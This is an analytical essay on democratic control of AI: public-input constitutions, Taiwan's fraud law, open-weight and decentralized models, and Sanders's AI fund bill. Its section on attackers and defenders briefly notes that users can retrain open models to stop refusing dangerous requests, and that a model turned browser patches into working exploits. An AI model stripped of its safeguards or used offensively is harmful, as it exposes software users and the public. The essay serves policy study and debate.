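Masley expected a public vote to make models far more conservative and unsure about evolution. On a test that compares a model's answers with opinion polls, both models' answers were closer to those of liberals than conservatives, and the public's principles did not measurably change that. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained at length why it was real, while the company's model refused to answer. This is some evidence against Masley's prediction, but a simple majority vote would have tested it better, because the need for broad agreement made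 conspiracy theories unlikely to become principles.

Nobody measured how closely either model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) still listed this as an open question more than a year later. Anthropic also thinks it probably made a mistake by training both models on the same prompts, since some of the public's principles may have had little to do with those prompts. So the participants could not know how much of what they asked for had affected the model.

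The two models were for research, and Anthropic did not apply the public's constitution to Claude, its commercial model. But in March 2024 Anthropic said it had added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models.

### OpenAI's programs and the Global Dialogues

OpenAI had started its own effort a few months before Anthropic published its results. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) announced ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratically deciding what rules AI systems should follow, within the law. The grants covered only how models behave, although SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that OpenAI thought democratic oversight could also help with issues such as economic impact. That June, a pilot with the Collective Intelligence Project went a little beyond model behavior. It asked Americans which AI risks concerned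 them most, and the organizers expected the answers to inform the criteria for releasing models, according to OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*.

Nearly 1,000 teams applied for the grants. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that many of the ten winners found that public opinion changed often, even from day to day. If so, a single vote is a weak basis for rules that a model may follow for a year. Some teams also found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, which could skew the results. Still, one team found agreement on divisive subjects. It wrote guidelines, including some on vaccine information, that each had more than 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents.

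In OpenAI's larger study, *Collective alignment* (August 2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries read prompts on sensitive subjects and ranked four possible answers to each. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80% of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had already been trained on human preference data, so the agreement doesn't depend on the Model Spec alone. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

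Researchers and AI systems turned these disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI then reviewed internally. The company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest, and it did not check the final proposals with the participants. It could reasonably argue that it should make the final decision, because the participants judged one conversation at a time and might not have noticed that a permissive rule could help someone manipulate voters on a large scale. But ordinary people can consider such risks if they have time and expert witnesses, as the Cambridge board did.

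OpenAI also wrote that it would be less likely to adopt changes to its highest-level rules, which users can't override, so the public had the least influence over the strongest rules. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents collective alignment as one way to help keep humanity in control of AI, which is a large claim for a process that ends with the company's own review.

Every two months, the Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues ask people around the world how they use AI, whether they trust it and what they want from it. More than 6,000 people in 70 countries took part in the first seven rounds, according to the project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*. Its *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that in a round on AI systems that act for their users, nearly half the participants wanted stricter rules for AI than for ordinary apps, and most held the builders primarily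 accountable. An eighth round asked 1,041 people in 64 countries how societies should share the wealth that AI creates, according to the project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*. The project asks bigger questions than the companies did, but it can only publish the answers and hope that someone with power acts on them.

### Taiwan's assembly and its fraud law

In early 2024, scammers targeted Facebook users in Taiwan with AI fakes of Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, giving investment advice in Mandarin. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, thinks the government's response shows how to keep AI in line with what people want. Tang (2025), in *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down*, describes how the government sent 200,000 text messages to random citizens asking what to do, and 447 of them deliberated in groups of ten. New laws had unanimous support in parliament within months,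 and Tang reports that the scam ads were gone by 2025.

The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *"Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity" Citizens' Deliberative Assembly* describes an assembly that met online for an afternoon on March 23, 2024, to discuss how large platforms should use AI to protect the integrity of information. Participants received a briefing booklet, debated in 44 groups, questioned experts, and answered a survey before and after. The ministry lists results for 17 proposals, none of which is about advertising or fraud.

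The discussion did change some minds. Support for requiring platforms to disclose their algorithms fell by 27.5 percentage points, to 55.6%. Other answers gave lawmakers little guidance. Afterward, 85.3% agreed that platforms should bear "primary responsibility" for information integrity and 86.2% agreed that the government should, so at least 71% must have agreed with both.

The government also wanted to regulate the platforms before it consulted the public. Two weeks before the assembly, Tang told legislators to expect a bill giving the government power over TikTok and other large advertising platforms (Taipei Times, 2024). The cabinet approved a separate set of anti-fraud bills in May, and the legislature passed the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act in July. Tang says the government translated the citizens' ideas into law, but the ministry claims only that the results "correspond" to the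 draft act. One part matches closely. The draft required advertisers to disclose AI-generated images of people, and 88% of participants wanted platforms to label AI-generated content. The assembly most likely helped build support for a law the government already intended to pass.

The participants were less typical of Taiwan than Tang suggests. Fewer than 1% of the people who got a text message sent a valid response. Tang says those chosen mirrored the population by education, among other things. But the organizers matched them by gender, age and region, and about 88% had a college degree or more.

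The law is binding and has been enforced. It covers six platforms, including Facebook and TikTok, owned by four companies. They must verify who their advertisers are and take down fraudulent ads within 24 hours of an official notice (Taipei Times, 2025). In mid-2025 the ministry fined Meta NT$15 million, about $500,000, for failing to disclose who had paid for ads (Taipei Times, 2025). That August it fined the company another NT$2.5 million for removing false ads too slowly (Taipei Times, 2025).

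So the ads were still appearing in 2025. Elsewhere Tang makes a more modest claim, citing official sources, that deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94%. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs, TikTok removed 45,063 scam ads in response to official reports between October 2025 and March 2026. Both figures could be true if there were a great many scams before the drop.

Enforcement also gave the state more power. The Taipei Times (2024) reported that the cabinet's anti-fraud package included greater surveillance powers for the police. Policing was not among the assembly's four topics. The citizens did discuss AI models, but Taiwan got only voluntary cooperation on them. In April 2024 the ministry met several international technology companies, which expressed "a positive attitude" toward letting a government center evaluate their models.

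### Lovely's objection

In November 2026 the journalist Garrison Lovely argued in his newsletter, Obsolete, that AI companies ask people how they would adjust the technology but never whether it should exist. The companies also decide what to do with the answers, so in his view they are conducting "little more than dressed up 'market research.'"

Lovely was responding to Amodei, who had just said he wanted "legitimate democratic processes" to govern AI. Lovely thinks any such process would start by deciding whether to build AI. He doubts that any country's public would vote for a technology designed to replace its labor, or would let AI systems improve themselves without human involvement.

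He is right about what the companies asked. The organizers of the 2023 experiment invited people to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", taking for granted that there would be a chatbot. Asking the larger question isn't difficult. In online forums that Taiwan held earlier, people could agree or disagree that governments should slow AI development, according to TIME's *Audrey Tang*. A company whose business depends on the answer has a reason to leave the question out.

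He is also right that the companies could ignore the answers, though calling the work "market research" is a little unfair. Companies usually keep market research private, whereas Anthropic published the public's constitution and both companies released their data, so outsiders can compare what people asked for with what the companies did. Tang similarly thinks of each published rule as a promise that journalists and researchers can test, but they can't force a company to keep it.

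The organizers of the 2023 experiment anticipated part of this criticism. Huang and colleagues warned that their work might distract people from the need for a public say in how companies make decisions, or that people might mistake the work for that say. Siddarth, who helped lead the experiment, wanted citizens' assemblies to consider risk assessments and the speed of deployment too, so that society would not have to trade participation for progress or safety. This is a fair defense of the experiment as a first step, but three years later the companies' programs were still mostly about how a model should answer.

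Amodei had not answered Lovely's questions when Lovely published them. He had discussed the narrower matter of model rules in a podcast that February, saying that a constitution might involve "systems of representative government having input". But he added, "I wouldn't do this today because the legislative process is so slow", and gave the same reason for caution about AI regulation in general. (He has also suggested that democratic governments might one day oversee AI jointly.)

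He has a point that a legislature would be a poor place to decide details such as how a chatbot should discuss the moon landing, particularly if the rules change every few months. But legislatures can set the limits and leave the details to an agency, as they do with medicines. They can also move quickly. Taiwan passed its fraud law about four months after the assembly, even though, as Tang points out, no party held a majority. However, few people would defend fraud, and a law against building more powerful AI would have much richer opponents.

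Tang agrees that elections alone are too slow for AI. In AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), Tang calls today's democracy "a low-bandwidth technology" because people vote only once every few years. Tang would consult the public more often, while Amodei's answer leaves companies to write the rules in the meantime. Slowness is an even weaker reason to keep the public out of Lovely's question, because a decision about whether to build something doesn't need revising every few months.

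Lovely is too sure how people would vote. In the poll on superhuman AI, most Americans wanted a delay until it is proven safe, which is different from giving it up. Democracies also seldom vote on inventions in advance. Nobody held a referendum on the car, and governments wrote traffic laws once people were driving. Lovely answers by imagining an entrepreneur who built the first nuclear weapon and was merely open to governments having a say in its use. People who expect AI to be an ordinary product can reject that comparison, but Amodei can't easily do so because he has warned that AI could be catastrophic.

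### Who could refuse

| | The companies' programs | Taiwan's fraud law |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The company, after asking the public | The legislature, after the government consulted citizens |
| Who can veto? | The company's executives; the participants cannot | A majority of legislators; the platforms cannot |
| Who can remove the deciders? | The company's board and owners | Voters |
| How far does their power reach? | Everyone who uses the model, in any country | Advertising on large platforms in Taiwan |
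| Can it be undone? | The company can rewrite the rules whenever it likes | The legislature can repeal the law |

Taiwan could make foreign companies obey because they wanted to sell advertising there. According to Global Compliance News' *Taiwan new anti fraud regulations for online advertising platforms* (2024), the government designated four foreign platform operators and asked each to name a legal representative in the country. This gave it someone to hold responsible. The government had no similar power over the makers of the tools that produced the fake Jensen Huang. If the 447 citizens had voted to stop companies in California from training more powerful models, the companies could have continued.

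## Releasing AI models for anyone to run

When the public advises a company or a government, it still depends on that company or government to act on the advice. Another way to prevent a concentration of power is to make capable AI so widely available that nobody can use it to dominate everyone else. A company that publishes a model's weights gives up control of that model, but it keeps its chips and data centers and can decide not to publish its next model.

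### What people get from a published model

A hospital can run a downloaded model on its own computers without sending patient records to anyone. A software company can build on the model knowing that the developer can't change it later. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, lists similar benefits in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), although it focuses mainly on the dangers.

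However, open models give the public less than the word "open" suggests. Scott (2026), in an article for the news site Truthout, writes that most releases leave out the complete training code and the details of the training data. Running the models at large scale also requires AI chips, a market Nvidia leads, and the big cloud companies' data centers. Scott concludes that people can use a corporate product but don't own any of the industry behind it.

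He is right about large-scale use, since one person with one copy can't match a company running a million. But individuals do better than he implies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match the best models within a year or less (*Open-weight models*). So a person can own something close to last year's best model, which protects them well against a company that cuts off its customers but poorly against one that uses its newest model to seize power.

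When a company releases a model's weights, outsiders can't count on it releasing the next model's. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 in 2023, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, as available only through Meta's own service. In 2026 many of the strongest open-weight models came from Chinese companies such as Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. If those companies stopped releasing weights, by choice or on their government's orders, people would still have the old models but would fall further behind over time.

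### How far open models lag

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capability score. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private, by an average of four months since January. Its estimate the previous October was about three months. Even a short lag can mean a large difference in ability. The gap in 2026 averaged 8 points on Epoch AI's score, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

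Other tests suggest a longer lag. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares scores on 17 tests and measures how long open models took to match each score after a closed model first reached it. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 matched several of its scores 4.3 months later. By this measure, open models were 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private questions.

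This is probably because some developers train their models on published test questions, or very similar ones. Part of the difference may be an error, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside hosting companies, which don't always set them up properly. But the researchers suspect the gap is even larger in real work, because closed developers have more paying customers to learn from.

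AISI measured only cyber skills, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2, published in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as a closed model released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it matched one released about seven months earlier. In 2025 open models had lagged closed ones by 6 to 10 months, so they seemed to be catching up.

It isn't clear that they still are. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that Britain's AISI had ever seen, and GLM-5.2 had not matched them. The US government's testing center, CAISI, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. AISI and CAISI later tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. It beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails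 frontier US models by a wide margin*. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated the lag in cyber skill at six to seven months.

All these figures compare models that companies have released or let outsiders test. A company may be using a better model internally, and it would use that one in a bid for power.

### Training a model over the internet

If companies stopped publishing weights, people could try to train a model together on their own computers. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, call this decentralized training, in which many owners contribute chips and nobody is in charge. They distinguish it from distributed training, in which one organization uses several data centers, as large companies already do.

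Slow home internet is the main technical obstacle to training large models over the internet, because chips constantly exchange updates to the model during training. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a large model would take 5,000 years if participants sent full updates over ordinary home connections. Engineers have found two main ways around this.

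The first approach is to give every participant a full copy of the model and let the copies train separately for a while before combining what they learned. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used this method to train a model with 72 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates compressed to less than 1/146 of their full size. The model scored 67.1% on a general knowledge test, against 65.6% for a similar-sized version of Llama 2, which Meta had trained on nearly twice as much text. That is impressive for a volunteer network, but Llama 2 was almost three years old by then.

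Anyone could in principle join the Covenant run, but the organizers expected each participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200 data-center chips. At least 70 participants contributed over the run, with no more than 20 in any round. A program called a validator scored their work and chose whose updates to include.

The second method splits the model into slices. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which 330 machines, most with consumer chips, trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters over 40 days. Each machine held one of seven slices. The run was 63% as efficient as training in an ordinary data center, even though machines joined and left hundreds of times.

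Its organizers, Pluralis Research, don't want participants to be able to copy the whole model. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) gives the economic reason: contributors can't recover training costs of hundreds of millions of dollars if anybody can take the weights for free. They could recover them if the model stayed inside the network and users paid for it. This might solve the funding problem, but only by giving up the free copying that makes open weights hard to control.

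Both projects are still far smaller than a frontier run. Engineers estimate the computation in a training run by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (pieces of text) and then by six. For Covenant this gives

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations

Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or about 1,000 times more. That is about 19,000 times as many as the Agora run used. The computing power used in decentralized training has been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with about 5-fold for frontier training. Epoch AI calculates that decentralized training would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held, but it doubts that volunteers can find enough chips and does not expect this to happen this decade.

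Kryś and colleagues add that large companies can quickly adopt any technique that proves useful, so better methods won't close the gap by themselves. They also warn that there might be no way to shut down a truly decentralized network, because no one person or company could do it.

So far these networks do have people in charge. Agora has a single gatekeeper program that admits every machine. Covenant AI left Bittensor, the blockchain network that hosted its run, in April 2026. It alleged that the network's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, was really in control, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%* (2026). The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* reports that Steeves denied a related charge about withholding payments but did not respond to the claim that he controlled the three-person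 key needed to upgrade the network. The allegation is unproven, but the dispute shows that it can be unclear who controls a network even when it has hundreds of participants.

### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, proposed "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, in a 2023 essay called *My techno-optimism*. He agrees with Andreessen that technology has done enormous good, but wants people to choose which technologies to speed up. He favors those that help people protect themselves without giving them power over others, such as vaccines, clean indoor air, secure software and tools for checking whether information is true.

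His argument is partly political. When attacking is easy, people need a strong protector, which can also oppress them. Easier defense lets small communities look after themselves. His examples include Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to conquer and helped it keep a decentralized government. If he is right, better defenses reduce the need for the kind of surveillance Bostrom describes.

Many inventions can be used for both defense and attack. A model that finds flaws in software can help the software's owner fix them, but it can also help anyone else exploit them. Buterin's approach of favoring defensive technologies therefore works much better for vaccines and air filters than for general-purpose AI.

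He also worried that wide access could lead to an unstable world of many competing AIs, none much stronger than the rest. In early 2025 he suggested that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two, in case milder rules were not enough. Although he was the best-known advocate of the decentralized approach, his proposal would require somebody to have the power to make that cut.

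### Barak and the open-weights letter

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, argued in July 2026 that nobody, including the AI itself, should have a monopoly on intelligence (Barak 2026, *All Watched Over*). Amodei once suggested that AI systems loyal to human values might decide how to distribute resources among people. Barak thinks this would make the AI a benevolent dictator, and that a model's character can't replace the democratic process, however well a company designs it.

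Barak compares today's AI with the room-sized IBM computers of the 1960s. Many people hated those machines as tools of the military and big business, until hobbyists helped create the personal computer. He admits AI is moving the other way, toward ever larger data centers. But he says people and legislators can still choose how to trade efficiency and safety against freedom.

Barak also recalls that real Soviet spies and terrorists led the United States to restrict liberty in ways that many people later regretted. This history is a good reason to distrust anyone who asks for power in the name of safety. It won't persuade someone who expects a single failure to kill everyone, because Americans survived their mistakes and could correct them. Barak wants the distribution of power "baked into the DNA" of AI, but he says little about how to keep the technology decentralized. Computing power is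 already concentrated, and he doesn't say who would spread it out.

On July 24, 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and groups published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The signatories argue that open weights create competition among developers, help customers avoid depending on a single supplier, and let more people look for flaws. They ask the government to help start-ups and researchers get computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also admit that a developer loses control of a model after releasing it, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

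The companies that signed the open-weights letter had business reasons for supporting it. Nvidia sells chips to people who run models, no matter who made the models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, none of the original signers sold access to a closed frontier model. Meta may be an exception because of Muse Spark. The letter also came four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models.

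More than 200 other companies and groups signed the letter within about ten days. Google and OpenAI were among them, although both sell mostly closed models, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported. Anthropic had not signed at that point. The letter doesn't commit any signer to publishing anything, so a company can support open weights in general, benefit from other companies' releases, and keep its own best model private.

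### Helping attackers and defenders

Publishing a model's weights helps both attackers and defenders. The developer can then no longer watch for misuse, ban users or fix weak safeguards. Users can often train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. If enough people use the model, even a tiny share of malicious users is dangerous unless defenses stop nearly all of them.

The usual reply is that restricting access weakens defenders too. If only five companies may use the best cyber models, a hospital has to rely on those companies to protect it, while a criminal or foreign state may steal the model anyway. The open-weights letter therefore argues that defenders need models about as good as the attackers'. For example, Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier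 on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

A critic quoted there answered that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. Epoch AI found a similar problem in October 2026, when GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack.

Who benefits therefore depends on how fast each side can act. The current lag between closed and open models helps defenders somewhat, since a software company can use the newest closed model to find flaws before a similarly capable open model appears. AISI calls this a short window for preparation. The lag helps only organizations that have access to the closed model and can repair their systems within a few months. It would help less against a biological weapon, because producing and distributing a vaccine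 usually takes much longer than fixing software.

### Dickens's plan to release AI in small steps

In August 2026 the blogger Michael Dickens described a way to spread AI without letting the leading developer get too far ahead. Everyone would first receive a personal AI assistant that is capable but not superintelligent. A developer would then make a slightly better one, and everyone would get that too before anybody built the next. This would continue until everyone had very powerful AI.

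The steps have to be small because the developer might keep an improvement for itself. If the new AI is only slightly better than the old one, everyone else's AIs can defeat it together, so the developer has a reason to share. If the improvement is too large, the developer can take over.

Dickens thinks this plan is less bad than many others, but not good. He gives it perhaps a 1 to 10% chance of overcoming the problem of a developer who won't share, and doubts it would help with people who misuse their assistants. A reader suggested pausing before each release to develop defenses against the new model's most dangerous uses. That would help, but someone would have to decide when the defenses were ready.

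Dickens also warns that many powerful AIs with different goals might threaten one another or go to war, and that beings without an AI assistant, such as farm animals, would get no protection from the balance of power.

### How large a step could be

Dickens gives no numbers, but the following illustration, which is not his, makes the condition easier to see. Suppose the leading developer owns a share *s* of the world's AI computing power and everyone else owns the rest. The leader's newest model gets *g* times as much useful work from each chip as the model everyone else has. The others are still stronger in total if

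g < (1 − s) / s

If the leader has 30% of the computing power, the limit is 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3.

The value of *g* depends on the length of the leader's lead and how quickly AI is becoming more efficient. If efficiency triples every year, a four-month lead means each of the leader's chips does as much work as about 1.4 of anyone else's, which is the cube root of 3 because four months is a third of a year. The three growth rates here are assumptions. The highest represents a world where AI does much of the research on its successors.

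| Yearly growth in efficiency | Value of *g* with a four-month lead | Who is stronger if the leader has 30% | Lead at which the two sides are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.4 | Everyone else | 9.3 months |
| 6 times | 1.8 | Everyone else | 5.7 months |
| 60 times | 3.9 | The leader | 2.5 months |

A four-month lag like the one Epoch AI measured would be tolerable at the two slower rates of progress but not at the fastest. With the 8-to-10-month lag on private tests, the two sides would be about even at the slowest rate, and the leader would be stronger at the other two. Rapid progress is therefore dangerous even if the lag between open models and the leader never grows.

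The leader's share matters just as much. With a 10% share the limit is 9, but with a 50% share it is 1, so any advantage would be enough. Epoch AI estimates that the largest single data center had less than 2% of the world's AI computing power in late 2025. But a company can own many data centers, and a government could take over several companies.

The most doubtful assumption is that everyone else acts together. If the owners of only half of the remaining computing power oppose the leader, the limit falls from 2.3 to about 1.2, and the leader is stronger in every row. Even at the slowest rate, owners of about 62% of it would have to join in. Each owner might prefer to wait for the others to fight, or to make a deal with the leader, much as soldiers go along with a coup when they expect everyone else to.

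The formula also assumes that:

- strength rises in step with useful work, so no single invention decides the conflict;
- attack and defense are equally difficult;
- the others notice the leader's new model in time and can turn their chips to the fight;
- the leader can't steal computing power. If it broke into another 10% of the world's supply, its share would be 40% and the limit would fall to 1.5.

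"Everyone else" is also less democratic than it sounds. Most of the remaining chips belong to other large companies and to governments, and ordinary people's assistants would mostly run on those chips. The formula therefore describes a balance among perhaps a few dozen organizations. That is better than control by one organization, but it gives the public little say unless people can influence those organizations.

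### Why the plan still needs an agreement

Nothing in Dickens's plan makes developers take small steps. A leader that expects its next model to be decisive has a strong incentive to keep the current one secret and hurry. Dickens therefore concludes that the plan needs a binding international agreement to advance slowly and not to let AI improve itself. Countries would have to monitor chips and be able to shut down a cheater's data centers. He thinks major countries should agree to stop building dangerous AI instead, since sharing it in small steps would be riskier and doesn't look any easier to arrange.

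An accelerationist could answer that competition already produces something like his plan. Companies release new models every few months, and open ones follow without any treaty. That has worked so far because companies earn money by selling access to their models. It would stop working if a company could gain more by keeping its best model to itself, for example to speed up its own research. Wide access can't prevent this, because people can only download what a company chooses to publish.

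So wide access still requires enforcement, though the enforcer in Dickens's plan would need little more than the power to forbid.

### Who controls a published model

The company that trains a model decides whether to publish it. Its shareholders or directors can usually remove the executives who make that decision, but users can't. Elected officials may be able to block a model, because a government can forbid publication in advance or ban businesses from using a foreign model. After publication, a ban can discourage use, but nobody can reliably stop a person who already has a copy from using it.

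A company that releases a model gains no direct power over the people who download it, and loses some of the power it had over them. They can alter the model or keep using an old version without asking permission. But the release affects people in every country, including those who never agreed to the risk and have no vote on it.

Publishing a model can't be undone, so a legislature that regrets it can only restrict the next one. The protection a published model gives its users is less permanent, because it weakens whenever a company trains a much better model and doesn't publish it.

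## Giving an elected government shares in AI companies, or command of them

A company that keeps its best model to itself still has owners and has to obey the law. In 2026 American officials tried to use ownership and the law to influence AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own half of every large AI company in the country. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop its last two limits on how the military could use its models, and punished the company when it refused.

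### Half of every company

Sanders introduced his bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, in the US Senate on June 18, 2026. It would tax AI companies in stock instead of money. A company with 100 shares would issue 100 new ones to the Treasury, so existing owners would keep their shares but own half as much of the company. The same would apply to each class of stock, so a founder whose special shares carry 60% of the votes would be left with 30%.

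Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but a company would owe more stock each time it issued new shares, including those it gave to employees, so the government's stake would stay at half. A company that underpaid could owe 60%.

The tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI. That includes companies that run AI data centers, sell AI chips, make advanced robots, or develop or sell models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The volunteer-trained Covenant model used about a twentieth of that threshold, and Grok 4 used about fifty times the threshold. A company with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off its AI business, and the government would get half of the AI business only. Google would have to separate its AI models from its search engine, which now depends on them.

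Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) noted that the bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. It is still the most detailed American plan for public ownership of AI, and Sanders wants it to give the public both money and votes.

### Where the $1,000 would come from

The fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations, and paying out 5% a year would give everyone in America more than $1,000, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 each for a population of a little over 340 million.

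Finding $350 billion in cash would be much harder. The bill rules out any payment that would require the fund to sell stock. (Roll Call reported that the fund couldn't sell at all, but the text doesn't ban all sales.) Sanders said the money would come from dividends. The owners of the other half of the shares would receive dividends too, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in total. Sanders admitted that many AI companies aren't profitable. If the companies paid out 1% of their value, which is closer to what large American companies usually pay, each person would get about $200. Congress would also have to approve the spending every year, and could spend the money on schools or health care instead.

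The two benefits also conflict. A commission that blocked a profitable model would shrink the public's dividends, and investors who expected this would probably pay less for the shares. Alaska has sent its residents yearly checks from its oil fund for decades, and the checks fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025. People who relied on an AI check might resent a commissioner who slowed AI down. Cambridge's officials became much less eager to restrain biotechnology once it offered jobs and tax revenue.

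### What half the votes could do

Sanders told reporters that he wanted the public to have "the ability to stand up and say no" to harmful developments. Shareholders have few chances to say no, however. They elect directors and approve mergers and charter changes, but they don't vote on whether to train or release a model.

Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, usually requires a majority of all the shares to approve a merger or a charter change. With exactly half the shares, the government could block either one. To approve one, it would need another shareholder's votes, and the directors would normally have to propose it first.

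Elections for directors are usually decided by the votes cast. Suppose a company has 200 shares, the government holds 100, and the owners of 80 other shares vote. The government has 100 of the 180 votes, about 56%, and can fill every seat up for election. Its directors could replace the chief executive or cancel a training run. So half the shares would usually give the government control of a company with many scattered shareholders. The bill requires the government to seat as many directors as its shares allow.

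The government would have less power against a single determined owner. If one trust held all the stock that elects a company's directors, the government would receive an equal amount of it. The two would then deadlock, and the sitting directors would normally stay in office. The government could still stop a merger, but it couldn't make the company run a safety test or delay a release.

The bill could also hinder what AI-risk advocates most want, a joint slowdown by all the leading companies. It forbids the government to use its votes in competing companies to coordinate how they compete. This would keep the government from fixing prices across an industry it half owns. But AI companies compete largely on how soon they release better models, so a joint slowdown might break the rule. If the government slowed only one company, the others would overtake it. Congress could write an exception,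 but it still couldn't require a Chinese developer to give the US Treasury half its stock.

### Who would choose the commissioners, and who could fire them

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would cast the government's votes. The president would choose the members from lists of candidates and appoint them to five-year terms with the Senate's approval. The Senate majority leader would supply the lists for the chair and for the members representing labor, AI expertise and national security. The Speaker of the House would supply the lists for the other three members. No more than four members could belong to the same party.

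The leaders of the majority in each chamber would write the lists of names, though Sanders's office describes the lists as bipartisan. The leaders would have to consult senior members of both parties about five of the seats, but not about the chair or vice chair. The rules against conflicts of interest are stricter. Commissioners couldn't own stock in AI companies, have worked for one in the previous two years, or take a job with one for five years after leaving the commission. The commission would also publish its votes every quarter, which is much more than the Atomic Energy Commission told the public.

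The commission would have a very broad mandate to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and the companies' financial solvency. Commissioners could cite worker welfare to stop a model that replaces employees, or cite solvency to release the same model.

Sanders's bill would let the president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Eleven days after he introduced it, the Supreme Court struck down a limit with the same wording in *Trump v. Slaughter*. President Trump had fired the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust and consumer law, because keeping them was "inconsistent with the Administration's priorities". The Court ruled 6-3 that he could fire them, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026). It left room for such limits only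 at an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power".

Before that, courts had relied on a 1935 precedent to protect the members of many such boards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The commission would sit inside the Treasury and use government property to carry out public policy. Supporters of the bill could argue that it would hold no executive power because it would only vote shares, as a pension fund does, but its location and role make that argument look weak.

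So a president could probably fire commissioners at will. Choosing replacements would be harder, since the lists and the Senate vote would still apply. But the bill doesn't say how many commissioners must be present for a decision. When Trump fired the two Democrats, he left the trade commission with two Republicans. A president could similarly fire everyone except a few allies and let them vote half the stock of the American AI industry.

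This makes the plan more democratic in one sense, since voters can remove a president but have no direct say over commissioners. But Sanders made the commission independent so that no single official would control it. Without that independence, control would rest with one person whom voters could remove only once every four years, much as the authority to launch nuclear weapons rests with the president.

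### The objection to mixing state and company

The American Action Forum, a center-right research group, calls the plan "state-directed capitalism". Its paper *An End to AI Competition?* argues that companies would succeed through political favor rather than good products. A supplier to AI companies might worry less about its product than about its standing with the White House. The AI companies might also use their government directors to ask for rules that keep out new competitors.

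The government would own half of any newcomer that succeeded, which weakens the worry about newcomers. The conflict over safety is more serious, because the officials who wrote the safety rules would belong to a government that profits when a risky model sells well. Governments already have this conflict because they tax companies' profits, but owning half the stock would make it much larger.

The most serious objection is that a government already has police, courts and an army. If it also controlled the companies that build the most capable AI, few organizations outside it could refuse to help a president who wanted to crush the opposition. 80,000 Hours describes a power grab of this kind.

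Sanders replies that private control is worse because "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" now decide the future of AI "with no democratic input". A customer can stop paying for a chatbot, but a translator who loses her job to one has no such leverage. At some companies, the founder holds so many votes that even the other shareholders can't remove him.

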